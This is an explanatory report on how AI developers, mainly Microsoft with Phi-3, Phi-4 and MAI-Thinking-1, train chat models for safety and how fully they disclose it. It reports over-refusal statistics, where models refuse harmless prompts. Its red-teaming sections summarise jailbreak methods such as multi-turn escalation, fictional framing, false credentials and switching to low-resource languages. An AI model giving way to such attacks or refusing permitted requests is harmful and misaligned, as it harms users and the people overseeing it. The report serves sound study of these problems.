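# What xAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft disclose about the safety training of their models

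## What is safety post-training, and what would a full account of it say?

Safety post-training is the part of training in which a developer tries to make a language model refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and otherwise behave safely. It follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to use language and acquires most of its knowledge. Developers of chat models commonly do some safety post-training, but what they publish about it can range from a single sentence to a paper with the data, method and results.

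Discussions of AI safety focus mostly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but xAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft also supply widely used models. xAI makes Grok, a family of chat models that also runs on the social network X. Mistral, a French startup, pitches its trillion-parameter flagship to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, as Nolan reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). It has released that model with open weights, which means anyone may download its parameters. Amazon sells its Nova models through its cloud business. Microsoft publishes Phi, a family of small open-weights models, and builds other models under the name MAI.

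### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The method they developed at OpenAI to address this difference is still the usual starting point for explaining post-training.

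Two requests from Xue, Qi and colleagues' *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) help show what each stage does. In the harmful one, a user wants the steps for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing sensitive documents from an office. In the harmless one, the user wants to get into an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Pretraining alone does little to make a model treat the two differently. The model may continue either request with an answer, more questions of the same kind or something unrelated, depending on what tends to follow such sentences in its training text.

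The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. For safety, the developer adds harmful prompts paired with refusals. The break-in request, for example, would be paired with a short reply declining to help, and training would make the model more likely to give that reply. A small share of such examples can have a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

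Training on refusals can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The break-in request contains harmless material (the cabinet, the documents, the phrase "explain the steps"), and the training example doesn't mark which words made the request harmful. Xue and colleagues tested this on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had lost its refusals through earlier fine-tuning. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, then gave it the same requests with the harmful part removed. The model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before the training and all of them afterwards. When they added ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and gave those four-fifths of the weight in training, the model still refused 71%.

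Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones worked better. With 248 cleaned-up requests paired with real answers, in place of about 22,000 general instructions, refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound risky, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. The share of harmful prompts that got past the model on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%, though it had been 86% before any safety training. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the exact rates are rough, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that they had fine-tuned on refusals, even if their models treated lawful requests in opposite ways.

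Many developers then add a stage that works on the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The chat model might sometimes refuse the break-in request and sometimes supply instructions; the refusal scores higher, so it becomes more common. For the lawful request, a useful answer has to score above a refusal. If the people comparing answers are too cautious, or have vague guidelines, the reward will push the model towards refusing both.

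OpenAI met this problem with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes undesired behaviour on both safe and unsafe prompts partly to underspecified instructions for labellers. An early version of the model gave a general overview of how to make a bomb but declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI added automatic graders, copies of GPT-4 following a written rubric, to reward refusals of harmful prompts and answers to prompts known to be safe. This and other measures reduced the model's tendency to comply with disallowed requests by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. Later methods reward different things. For example, the safe-completion training that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores how safe and helpful the answer is, whether or not it is a refusal.

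*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler alternative, DPO, which trains on preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The developer needs only pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gets such pairs by sampling three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself, and keeps a pair when the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe response. For the break-in request, the refusal would be the preferred response. A developer who wants to avoid over-refusal also needs pairs for the lawful request, with the refusal as the rejected response.

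SFT and DPO can teach different things. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, SFT taught the model how to phrase a refusal and DPO taught it when to refuse. Adding DPO cut false refusals to 11% of harmless prompts, while the model still refused every harmful one. This result is for a single language, and the two methods' effects may be less distinct elsewhere.

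Safety work can also start before SFT. Some developers filter harmful material out of the pretraining text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves part of the safety training ahead of SFT, then tests whether its effects last through fine-tuning that contains no safety examples.

### Filters, system prompts and test scores

Someone who sends the break-in request to a commercial chatbot and gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model's training, a runtime filter or a system prompt. A runtime filter is a separate classifier that blocks inputs or outputs while the model is in use, so a blocked request may never reach the model. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of the conversation. Filters and system prompts don't change the model's parameters, so people who download an open-weights model get the effects of its training but can leave out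 the other safeguards.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a system prompt alone can change a model's behaviour. The test pairs safe and unsafe requests that look alike, such as killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) and killing a person. The researchers ran an early Mistral model with and without a system prompt that asked for safe behaviour, keeping the parameters identical. The prompt raised full refusals of unsafe requests from 23.5% to 87.5%, and of safe requests from 0.8% to 9.6%.

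OpenAI takes a more modest view of system prompts. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company writes that they have a more limited effect on outputs than changes in post-training do. The remark concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the two findings need not conflict, since a prompt may move a permissive model a long way on refusals and still do little about an ingrained habit. Either way, a score is hard to interpret unless the developer states which prompt was in place. xAI found that one added line telling Grok 4 Fast to be truthful cut its MASK dishonesty rate from 0.47 to 0.21. (This rate is the share of test questions on which a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes elsewhere.)

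Developers' documents often group these safeguards together. In the introduction to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI mentions demonstrations of correct refusals, a fixed system prompt and input filters in two consecutive sentences, then reports that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests. That figure is useful to customers, who get the model with all these safeguards in place. But xAI gives no matching figure for the model without the system prompt, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the refusal training contributed.

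Even a score for the bare model measures its behavior and doesn't show how the developer trained it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three training methods to three open models and found that the method, not just the data, changed how refusal works inside the model. None of the methods produced refusals that were at once robust to damage in a few components, easy to correct with small edits and achieved with little loss of general ability. Models with the same refusal score may therefore differ in how easily their refusals break.

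Developers sometimes use evaluations in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward during training. It then separately reported results for the finished model. On a fixed set of test conversations, the standard GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for its predecessor. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, is also a form of testing, and it becomes part of training only when the developer trains on what the testers find.

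### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

Most of what developers disclose about safety training appears in three kinds of document: model cards, system cards and technical reports. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one to two pages on a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people and its limitations. They asked for basic information about training but wrote that developers should not have to reveal proprietary techniques, so the limits of today's cards are partly by design. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta (2022) later proposed system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to describe how the components of a whole product interact. In practice developers use the two names loosely, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and many cards now run to far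 more than two pages. A technical report is a longer paper on how a model was built and how it performs. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) observes that such reports can exceed 50 pages of dense technical language, which suits researchers better than most other readers.

None of these labels guarantees any particular content, and a developer's disclosures can shrink from one model to the next. *AI System Disclosures*, a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives Meta as an example. Meta broke down the first LLaMA model's training data by source, but described Llama 2's only as a new mix of publicly available data.

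Fuller disclosure would help outsiders judge whether academic findings apply to commercial products. Academic work on safety training mostly uses small open models, and whether its findings apply to a product depends on whether the developer used a similar method. Röttger and colleagues suspected that over-refusal came from training data in which words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests, but they could not easily check because neither Meta nor Mistral had published the details of its data. Disclosure can also show outsiders which published methods a developer has drawn on, so that they can test the product for those methods' known weaknesses. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, xAI cites two OpenAI papers, on deliberative alignment and on safe-completion training, as models for parts of its own procedure.

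### A six-item checklist

There is no agreed standard for what an account of safety training should contain. The checklist below is this report's own, and the example sentences are invented.

| Item | Vague | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | "We design our models to be safe and responsible." | "The model should refuse to help with burglary but should answer people who are locked out of their own property." |
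| Data | "We used high-quality safety data." | "We used 20,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 30,000 harmless look-alikes with full answers. Another company's model wrote a third of the responses." |
| Method | "We applied state-of-the-art alignment techniques." | "We ran SFT on these examples, then one round of DPO in which every rejected response was either unsafe or a needless refusal." |
| Measured effect | "Safety training made the model much safer." | "With no filter or system prompt, the model answered 34% of harmful prompts before safety training and 5% after it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1% to 4%." |
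| Known failures | "The model may occasionally produce harmful content." | "The model still answers 19% of harmful prompts when a user spreads the request over several messages." |
| Model covered, with its date | "Our models undergo safety training." | "This account covers version 2.1, released on 3 March 2026. We retrained version 2.2 on different data." |

The vague column is close to what real model cards contain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, without explaining how the developer tested the model or where it failed. The paper also identifies a gap in what developers disclose about data. A model trained on another model's outputs may inherit that model's style of refusal, and users can't know this unless the developer tells them.

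Measured effect is probably the most demanding item, because it requires a comparison in which only the safety training changes. Yuan and colleagues showed that this is feasible by training two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. They varied only the kind of safety training. Comparing an old product with a new one gives weaker evidence, since much else will have changed.

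Developers can object that openness helps attackers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises a trade-off between transparency and security. The objection is strongest for known failures, because attackers could use a detailed list of weaknesses. It is much weaker for the other items, and even for failures a developer can publish the success rate of each type of attack and withhold the prompts that worked.

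## How did Microsoft train Phi-3 for safety, and what did it report?

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, July 2024) is the most detailed account of safety training from any of the four developers. It describes how Microsoft trained three chat models from Phi-3, one generation of its small Phi models. They have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest, Phi-3-mini, can run on a phone. An August update to the paper added the newer Phi-3.5 models.

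The Phi-3 models are small, so a safety procedure that was good enough for them might fall short on a much larger model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), a retrospective on the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, notes that small models are likely to have only rudimentary knowledge of subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also reports that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

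### One turn of the "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft called its procedure a "break-fix" cycle. A red team looked for weaknesses, the training team fixed what it could with further training, and the red team then tried again.

Each turn began with data, and Haider and colleagues name two public datasets among their sources. One comes from Anthropic and, according to *Direct Preference Optimization*, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a label showing which one a person preferred. The other is BeaverTails, which contains 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons between answers (Ji, Liu and colleagues, *BeaverTails*, 2023). It covers 14 kinds of harm, including terrorism, financial crime and animal abuse. These are the sizes of the public releases, and Microsoft does not report how much of either it used.

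Before training on this material, the team had GPT-4 write new responses. This was probably necessary for BeaverTails, because a small research model had written the original answers and annotators had marked 55% of the question-answer pairs unsafe. The team also turned harmful questions into instructions, a technique from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). For example, a question about how to burgle a house becomes an instruction to write a guide to burgling one. The model can then learn to refuse the request in either form.

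Bianchi and colleagues also reported how much safety data they used, which Microsoft did not do for Phi-3. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Adding a few hundred, or about 3% of the mix, made the model substantially safer, but adding too many made it refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The proportion of safety data can therefore determine whether a model is permissive, balanced or overcautious.

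Microsoft included safety examples in both SFT and DPO, alongside ordinary material on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. For DPO, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), it used examples of unwanted behaviour as the rejected responses. The training team then produced several candidate models from different selections of data, tested each for safety and general quality, and passed the best to the red team. Those tests must have given Microsoft some idea of how different data affected the models, but it has not published the results.

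The red team worked independently of the people who trained the model. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the team's software for automating red-team tests, reports that the team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and testing candidate models, and sent the models more than a thousand prompts in all. The tests covered 15 harm categories, including hate speech, sexual and violent content, phishing, election information and weapons of mass destruction. Testers played two kinds of adversary, each in two settings.

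| | Single prompt | Conversation of five or eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary, who simply asks | A direct request in English | GPT-4 plays the user and keeps pressing for harmful content |
| Intermediate adversary, who tries to get round the safeguards | The same requests, disguised or combined with publicly known jailbreaks | Human testers lead up to the harmful request gradually |

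With a single prompt, the model only has to detect one harmful request, while in a conversation it has to detect where the exchange is heading, even though each message may look innocent by itself. The team checked the software's scores by hand and corrected them where necessary.

Neither adversary was an expert, and neither retrained the model, which anyone who downloads open weights can do. The red team also ran the same tests on open models from Google, Mistral and Meta for comparison, but Haider and colleagues do not give the results.

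After each round, Microsoft built new datasets around the weaknesses the red team reported and turned them into SFT examples or DPO pairs, whichever worked better. Microsoft does not give the number of rounds. It later used the same approach on Phi-4, and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that red teaming again led to further safety post-training.

### How DPO learns from one safety pair

DPO works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from preferring the right responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* averages this loss over all the pairs in the dataset. For a single pair, in simplified notation, it is:

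$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right]\right)$$

- $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected response.
- $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities that a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT, gives to the same two responses.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model keeps to the reference.
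- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Take the instruction to write a guide to breaking into a house. The preferred response is a short refusal and the rejected response is the guide. Suppose that the reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.20 and the guide 0.40. (The numbers are invented. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.)

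At the start of DPO, the model and the reference are identical. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69.

Suppose that training raises the probability of the refusal to 0.60 and cuts that of the guide to 0.10. The refusal is then three times as likely as under the reference model, and the guide is a quarter as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −1.39, a difference of about 2.48. Multiplying by $\beta$, which is 0.1 by default in the paper, gives 0.248. $\sigma$ of that is 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.58. If training had instead moved the refusal to 0.10 and the guide to 0.60, the loss would have risen to 0.75.

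A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same improvement would lower the loss to 0.25, leaving less to gain from moving further. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In the example, the weight starts at 0.50, falls to 0.44 after the improvement and would rise to 0.53 after the mistake. In the DPO paper's experiments, the model could degenerate without this weighting.

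The formula favours whichever response is marked as preferred. When a pair comes from a harmless request, the refusal is the rejected response, so training makes it less likely. Microsoft does not report how many pairs of each kind it used or its value of $\beta$.

### What the tests found

Haider and colleagues compared the finished models with Phi-2, the previous generation, and with three open models from other developers. For the first five rows below, GPT-4 played a hostile user over several turns and then graded the replies. The first row is an average score from 0 to 4, and the next four are the share of replies at or above a set severity. The last two rows come from XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe requests that look alike.

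| | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support in the prompt (0–4, lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Gives out protected third-party content | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continues harmful content | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
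| Summarises harmful content | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Gives way to a jailbreak | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Refuses harmful prompts (higher is better) | 75.0% | 96.5% | 79.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Refuses harmless prompts (lower is better) | 23.2% | 26.4% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.4% |

Microsoft describes the Phi-3 models as better than or comparable to the other models on its internal tests, which is roughly right. Phi-3 did best at not continuing harmful content, while Llama 3 did best at not summarising it. But a low rate on the jailbreak test is weak evidence of thorough refusal training, because the test hardly distinguishes cautious models from permissive ones. Phi-2 refused almost none of the harmful prompts in XSTest and Phi-3-small refused nearly all of them, yet their jailbreak rates were only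 about four points apart.

Microsoft also used GPT-4 at every stage, to write some of the training responses, act as the attacker and grade the results. The grades may therefore favour models that learned to answer as GPT-4 does. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledged a similar bias when they used an OpenAI tool to grade models trained on another OpenAI model's text.

On XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 66 of the 250 harmless prompts, and Phi-3-mini refused 58 while still failing to refuse a quarter of the harmful ones. Haider and colleagues present this as a familiar trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Llama 3's results suggest that the trade-off need not be so steep. It refused more harmful prompts than either Phi-3-mini or Phi-3-medium, but only six harmless ones. The paper says that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates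 the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused five times as many harmless prompts.

The three Phi-3 models struck quite different balances between refusing and answering requests, even though Microsoft put them through the same red-teaming process. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the two larger models used the same safety datasets as Phi-3-mini, with slightly more samples. No one could have predicted how often each model refuses from a description of the data alone.

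Two further benchmarks, DecodingTrust and ToxiGen, mostly measure whether a model recognises a problem in a prompt, such as a stereotype or veiled hate speech. On ToxiGen, the Phi-3 models scored between 0.76 and 0.86, ahead of Mistral at 0.68 and Gemma at 0.57. No model led in every DecodingTrust category. Phi-3-small, for example, had the best privacy score and the worst fairness score. Haider and colleagues warn that DecodingTrust does not test what a model writes, so it offers little evidence about refusals.

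Most of this testing was in English, as was the post-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" when the red team tried the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But in the safety paper, on a benchmark with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-mini refused 88% of the prompts in German and 87% in French, compared with 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. The test may account for some of this gap, since Mistral's Nemo model showed a similar one, and a reply that isn't a refusal is not always harmful. Still, customers in Japan could not safely rely on the English results.

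MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* provides some outside evidence on Phi-3.5. Using single English prompts, MLCommons graded Phi-3.5-MoE, the largest model in the family, "Very Good" and Phi-3.5-mini "Good", the same grade as GPT-4o. "Good" means that a model gave between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference based on two of the safest small open models. In French, MLCommons tested Phi-3.5-mini without any filters and again graded it "Good". These results support Microsoft's claim that the models are reasonably safe by the standards of their time, but they don't measure over-refusal, because the grades count only violations.

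### Where the 75% figure comes from

In July 2024 Microsoft said on its Azure blog that the break-fix method had "significantly reduced harmful content by 75%". The figure, from a chart in the safety paper, is the average drop in the share of harmful responses. Haider and colleagues measured it by running a set of the red team's prompts through models from before and after several rounds of the cycle and counting the harmful responses in several categories.

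The blog left out most of the information needed to interpret that number. Lopez Munoz and colleagues reprint the chart, which shows 7 of the 15 harm categories, and identify the model as Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three. They write that harmful content fell significantly in all the categories, but give no average for the full set.

The 75% is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how much harmful content remained. A fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% would both qualify. The red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers, so the percentages in the chart are higher than ordinary use would produce, according to the paper. They don't measure how often Phi-3 misbehaves in everyday conversation.

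A more serious doubt is that the test prompts may have overlapped with the training data. Microsoft built that data around weaknesses the red team had found, then measured progress on prompts the red team had used. If the same prompts or close variants influenced the training data, the model would improve more on them than on new ones. Haider and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test prompts separate from the training data.

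The baseline is also unclear. The paper compares models before and after several rounds of safety training in one sentence, and models with and without safety alignment in the next. A model that has had one round of safety training is a different baseline from a model that has had none. The figure also doesn't account for over-refusal, since a model that refused every request would score a 100% reduction. The paper gives no XSTest scores from before the safety training, so readers can't tell how many of Phi-3-mini's 58 needless refusals the training caused.

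The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives a cleaner comparison for a different Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-Vision, which accepts images as well as text. It reports the model's scores with and without safety post-training on three safety benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 10. The training raised the scores from 7.06 to 8.16, from 3.56 to 5.44 and from 4.66 to 9.10. These gains are uneven, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage for the effect of safety training. The comparison also tests SFT and DPO only together, so it cannot show what each contributed.

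### How the account measures up to the checklist

Microsoft provides something under all six headings of the checklist, but leaves important gaps in most of them.

| Item | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Broad areas of harm; harmless prompts should get an answer | Rules for borderline requests |
| Data | Two public datasets, rewriting by GPT-4, new data based on red-team findings | Amounts used, the share GPT-4 wrote, the in-house data |
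| Method | Repeated rounds of SFT and DPO | Number of rounds, mixing ratios, training settings |
| Measured effect | The 75% figure; scores for the vision model with and without safety training | The effect of each step; needless refusals before and after |
| Known failures | Weaker performance outside English, stereotypes, drift in long conversations | Success rates for each type of attack |
| Model covered, with its date | Named models; paper of July 2024, extended in August | Which release of Phi-3-mini the results describe |

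The last gap exists because Microsoft retrained Phi-3-mini in June 2024, two months after releasing it. Microsoft describes the known failures mostly through general warnings that would fit almost any language model. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* is more specific about the vision model, which sometimes deciphered captchas (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and described scam images. Microsoft attributes this partly to abilities, such as reading text in images, that the model learned from ordinary training data.

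Microsoft's documents also describe the method differently. The model cards *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)* and *Phi-3.5-MoE instruct (128k)* list proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, between SFT and DPO. Haider and colleagues mention only SFT and DPO, although their extended paper covers both models. Microsoft may have added a stage for Phi-3.5 without updating its description of the method, or the cards, last updated in June 2025, may describe later versions. Either way, a researcher trying to reproduce the training would not know which algorithms to run.

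Security concerns can explain few of these omissions, because knowing a mixing ratio, a value of $\beta$ or the number of rounds would hardly help an attacker.

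## Did Microsoft describe its later and larger models as fully?

Microsoft wrote much less about safety for the Phi models after Phi-3. But in June 2026 it published a long account of its safety work on MAI-Thinking-1, a commercial model with about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as Phi-3-medium.

### Phi-4 and its successors

The *Phi-4 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes mostly the same safety approach that Microsoft used for Phi-3. It summarizes that approach in nearly the same words as the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, listing safety alignment in post-training, red teaming, and automated tests across dozens of harm categories. Microsoft again drew on Anthropic's preference data and BeaverTails, changed them in ways inspired by Bianchi and colleagues, and added several datasets of its own.

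The main new information is a set of scores, which Microsoft printed beside those of the Phi-3 models. Of these, Phi-3-medium is the closest to Phi-4 in size.

| | Phi-3-medium | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives out protected third-party content | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Gives way to a jailbreak | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| Summarises harmful content | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Continues harmful content | 1.0% | 3.6% |

Phi-4 did better than Phi-3 on three of these tests and worse on the fourth, where it had the highest rate of the eight models Microsoft compared. The Phi-3 scores match those in the *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* paper, so Microsoft probably reused them. If it had since changed the model that plays the user or grades the replies, part of the difference between the Phi-3 and Phi-4 scores would come from that change. None of the four tests measures needless refusals, a weakness of Phi-3.

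An outside review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), gave Microsoft credit for describing Phi-4's limitations and red teaming. It did not give credit for safety evaluations because the published results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

By March 2026 Microsoft had a Phi model that reasons at length and accepts images. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes its safety data as a mixture of public datasets and internally generated examples of requests to refuse. The data covers detecting hateful content, refusing harmful requests and reasoning safely under adversarial prompts. In an automated test, the defect rate was 1.4% with text prompts and 4.5% with images. These rates are for the finished model, whereas Microsoft had published scores for Phi-3.5-Vision with and without safety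 post-training. The evaluation builds on the one for an earlier model, so readers need to consult the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) for the method.

### How Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1

A division called Microsoft AI builds the MAI models. Its earlier releases include MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that Microsoft (2025) dates to April 2025, and a general-purpose model called MAI-1-preview. The technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes safety training in far more detail than the Phi-4 report does.

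Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into a single model.

Microsoft AI sorted the safety prompts for the third specialist into two groups. Harmful prompts call for a refusal or a partial refusal with a safe alternative. They came from hired writers, internal red-team exercises and automated attacks. Borderline prompts touch on a sensitive subject but should be answered. Some came from a collection the company had kept from earlier rounds of training, and others from ordinary training data that its safety annotation had flagged as sensitive but answerable.

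AI judges scored each response on whether it complied with policy, whether it was right to refuse or answer, and whether its tone was appropriate. A response about self-harm, for example, should acknowledge the user's difficulty without moralising. A separate reward model, trained only on human preferences, scored general quality.

Microsoft AI found that it could not simply average these scores. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy still got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. In an invented example, a well-written guide to burgling a house scores 0.9 for quality and 0 for compliance, while a refusal scores 0.2 for quality and 1 for compliance. If quality counts for 60% of the reward and compliance for 40%, the guide gets 0.54 and the refusal 0.52, so training would favour the guide.

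The company addressed this with a gate that gives the minimum reward to any response the judge marks as non-compliant, however good it is otherwise. Only compliant responses get the weighted average. In the example, the guide's reward drops to zero and the refusal's stays at 0.52. But if the judge misses a violation, the quality score can still reward a harmful answer. Microsoft AI describes what the judges look for, but its account of the reward does not name the model that does the judging.

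Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a single reward that penalizes both unsafe answers and needless refusals, combining them according to the severity of the potential harm. Because of a gate in the reward, an unsafe answer loses the whole reward, while a needless refusal loses only part of the average.

A separate reward for honesty depended on accuracy and confidence. Confident correct answers earned the most, and confident false ones were penalized the most. Hesitant correct answers earned less, to discourage the model from hedging everything, and declining to answer was neutral. Some training questions had false premises, so no straightforward answer would be right.

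Microsoft AI combined the three specialists by fine-tuning one model on their outputs. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because solutions to science and coding problems are much longer. The company reports that this imbalance did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. It finished with a lighter round of reinforcement learning focused on safety, over-refusal and style.

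### What the tests of MAI-Thinking-1 found

Microsoft AI tested the model with about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, built from 2,500 harmful scenarios. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple disguises, such as a standard jailbreak template | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Combined techniques, including mixed languages | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
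| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies or run over several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

In these results, the model performed roughly as well as its rivals. The rivals' figures may make them look safer than they are on their own, because those figures include the effect of their providers' safety filters. Still, about one in 23 attacks using simple disguises worked against the model, as did more than one in four adaptive attacks.

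Microsoft AI also measured over-refusal by plotting safety on high-risk prompts against helpfulness on low-risk ones. It reports that MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight harm categories, where "better" meant "above and/or to the right" on the chart. The five could therefore include categories in which MAI-Thinking-1 was safer but refused more harmless requests, or the reverse.

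Red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns, on successive versions of the model. They identified six recurring kinds of attack, including fictional framing, false professional credentials, forged official documents and repeated requests to expand on a cautious answer. This description is more informative than the general warnings in the Phi-3 documents, even though Microsoft AI did not publish the prompts.

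The company turned these findings into training data. Successful attacks in its priority categories fell by about 22% between the version before these fixes and the final candidate. Jailbreaks fell by about 44%, hate and fairness problems by 43%, child safety problems by 30% and mental health attacks by 20%. Like the 75% figure for Phi-3, these are relative reductions. The overall reduction is smaller than that for every listed category except mental health, so either mental health attacks made up a large part of the total or the model improved less in categories not listed here.

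Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contractors tested the model separately and found that it would supply content in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to supply in English. Microsoft AI added training data in the affected languages and reports closing a "significant portion" of the gap, but gives no number. The Phi-3.5 models, a quite different family, had also refused less often in some languages than in others.

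MAI-Thinking-1 can use tools and carry out long coding tasks, but the internal red team did not test it as an agent. Microsoft AI also left structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of the release. It did test how the model responds to CBRN prompts, but a refusal score doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals. That question matters more for a trillion-parameter model than for Phi-3-mini.

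Microsoft AI also explains how safety scores affect the decision to release a model, which the Phi-3 paper does not. Each candidate has to pass a fixed set of safety tests without doing worse than the last accepted version. To set the pass mark, Microsoft AI plots the best combinations of safety, over-refusal and general quality that its recent training runs achieved. It finds the point at which more safety starts to worsen the other two too much, and sets the mark at a fixed percentile along that curve.

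This makes the pass mark relative. A candidate that passes is about as safe as the company could make it without unacceptable trade-offs, which may not be safe enough. The rule against doing worse than the last version gives some protection against gradual decline, but it can't apply to a first release. The company doesn't disclose the percentile or the resulting scores, so outsiders can't judge how strict the test is.

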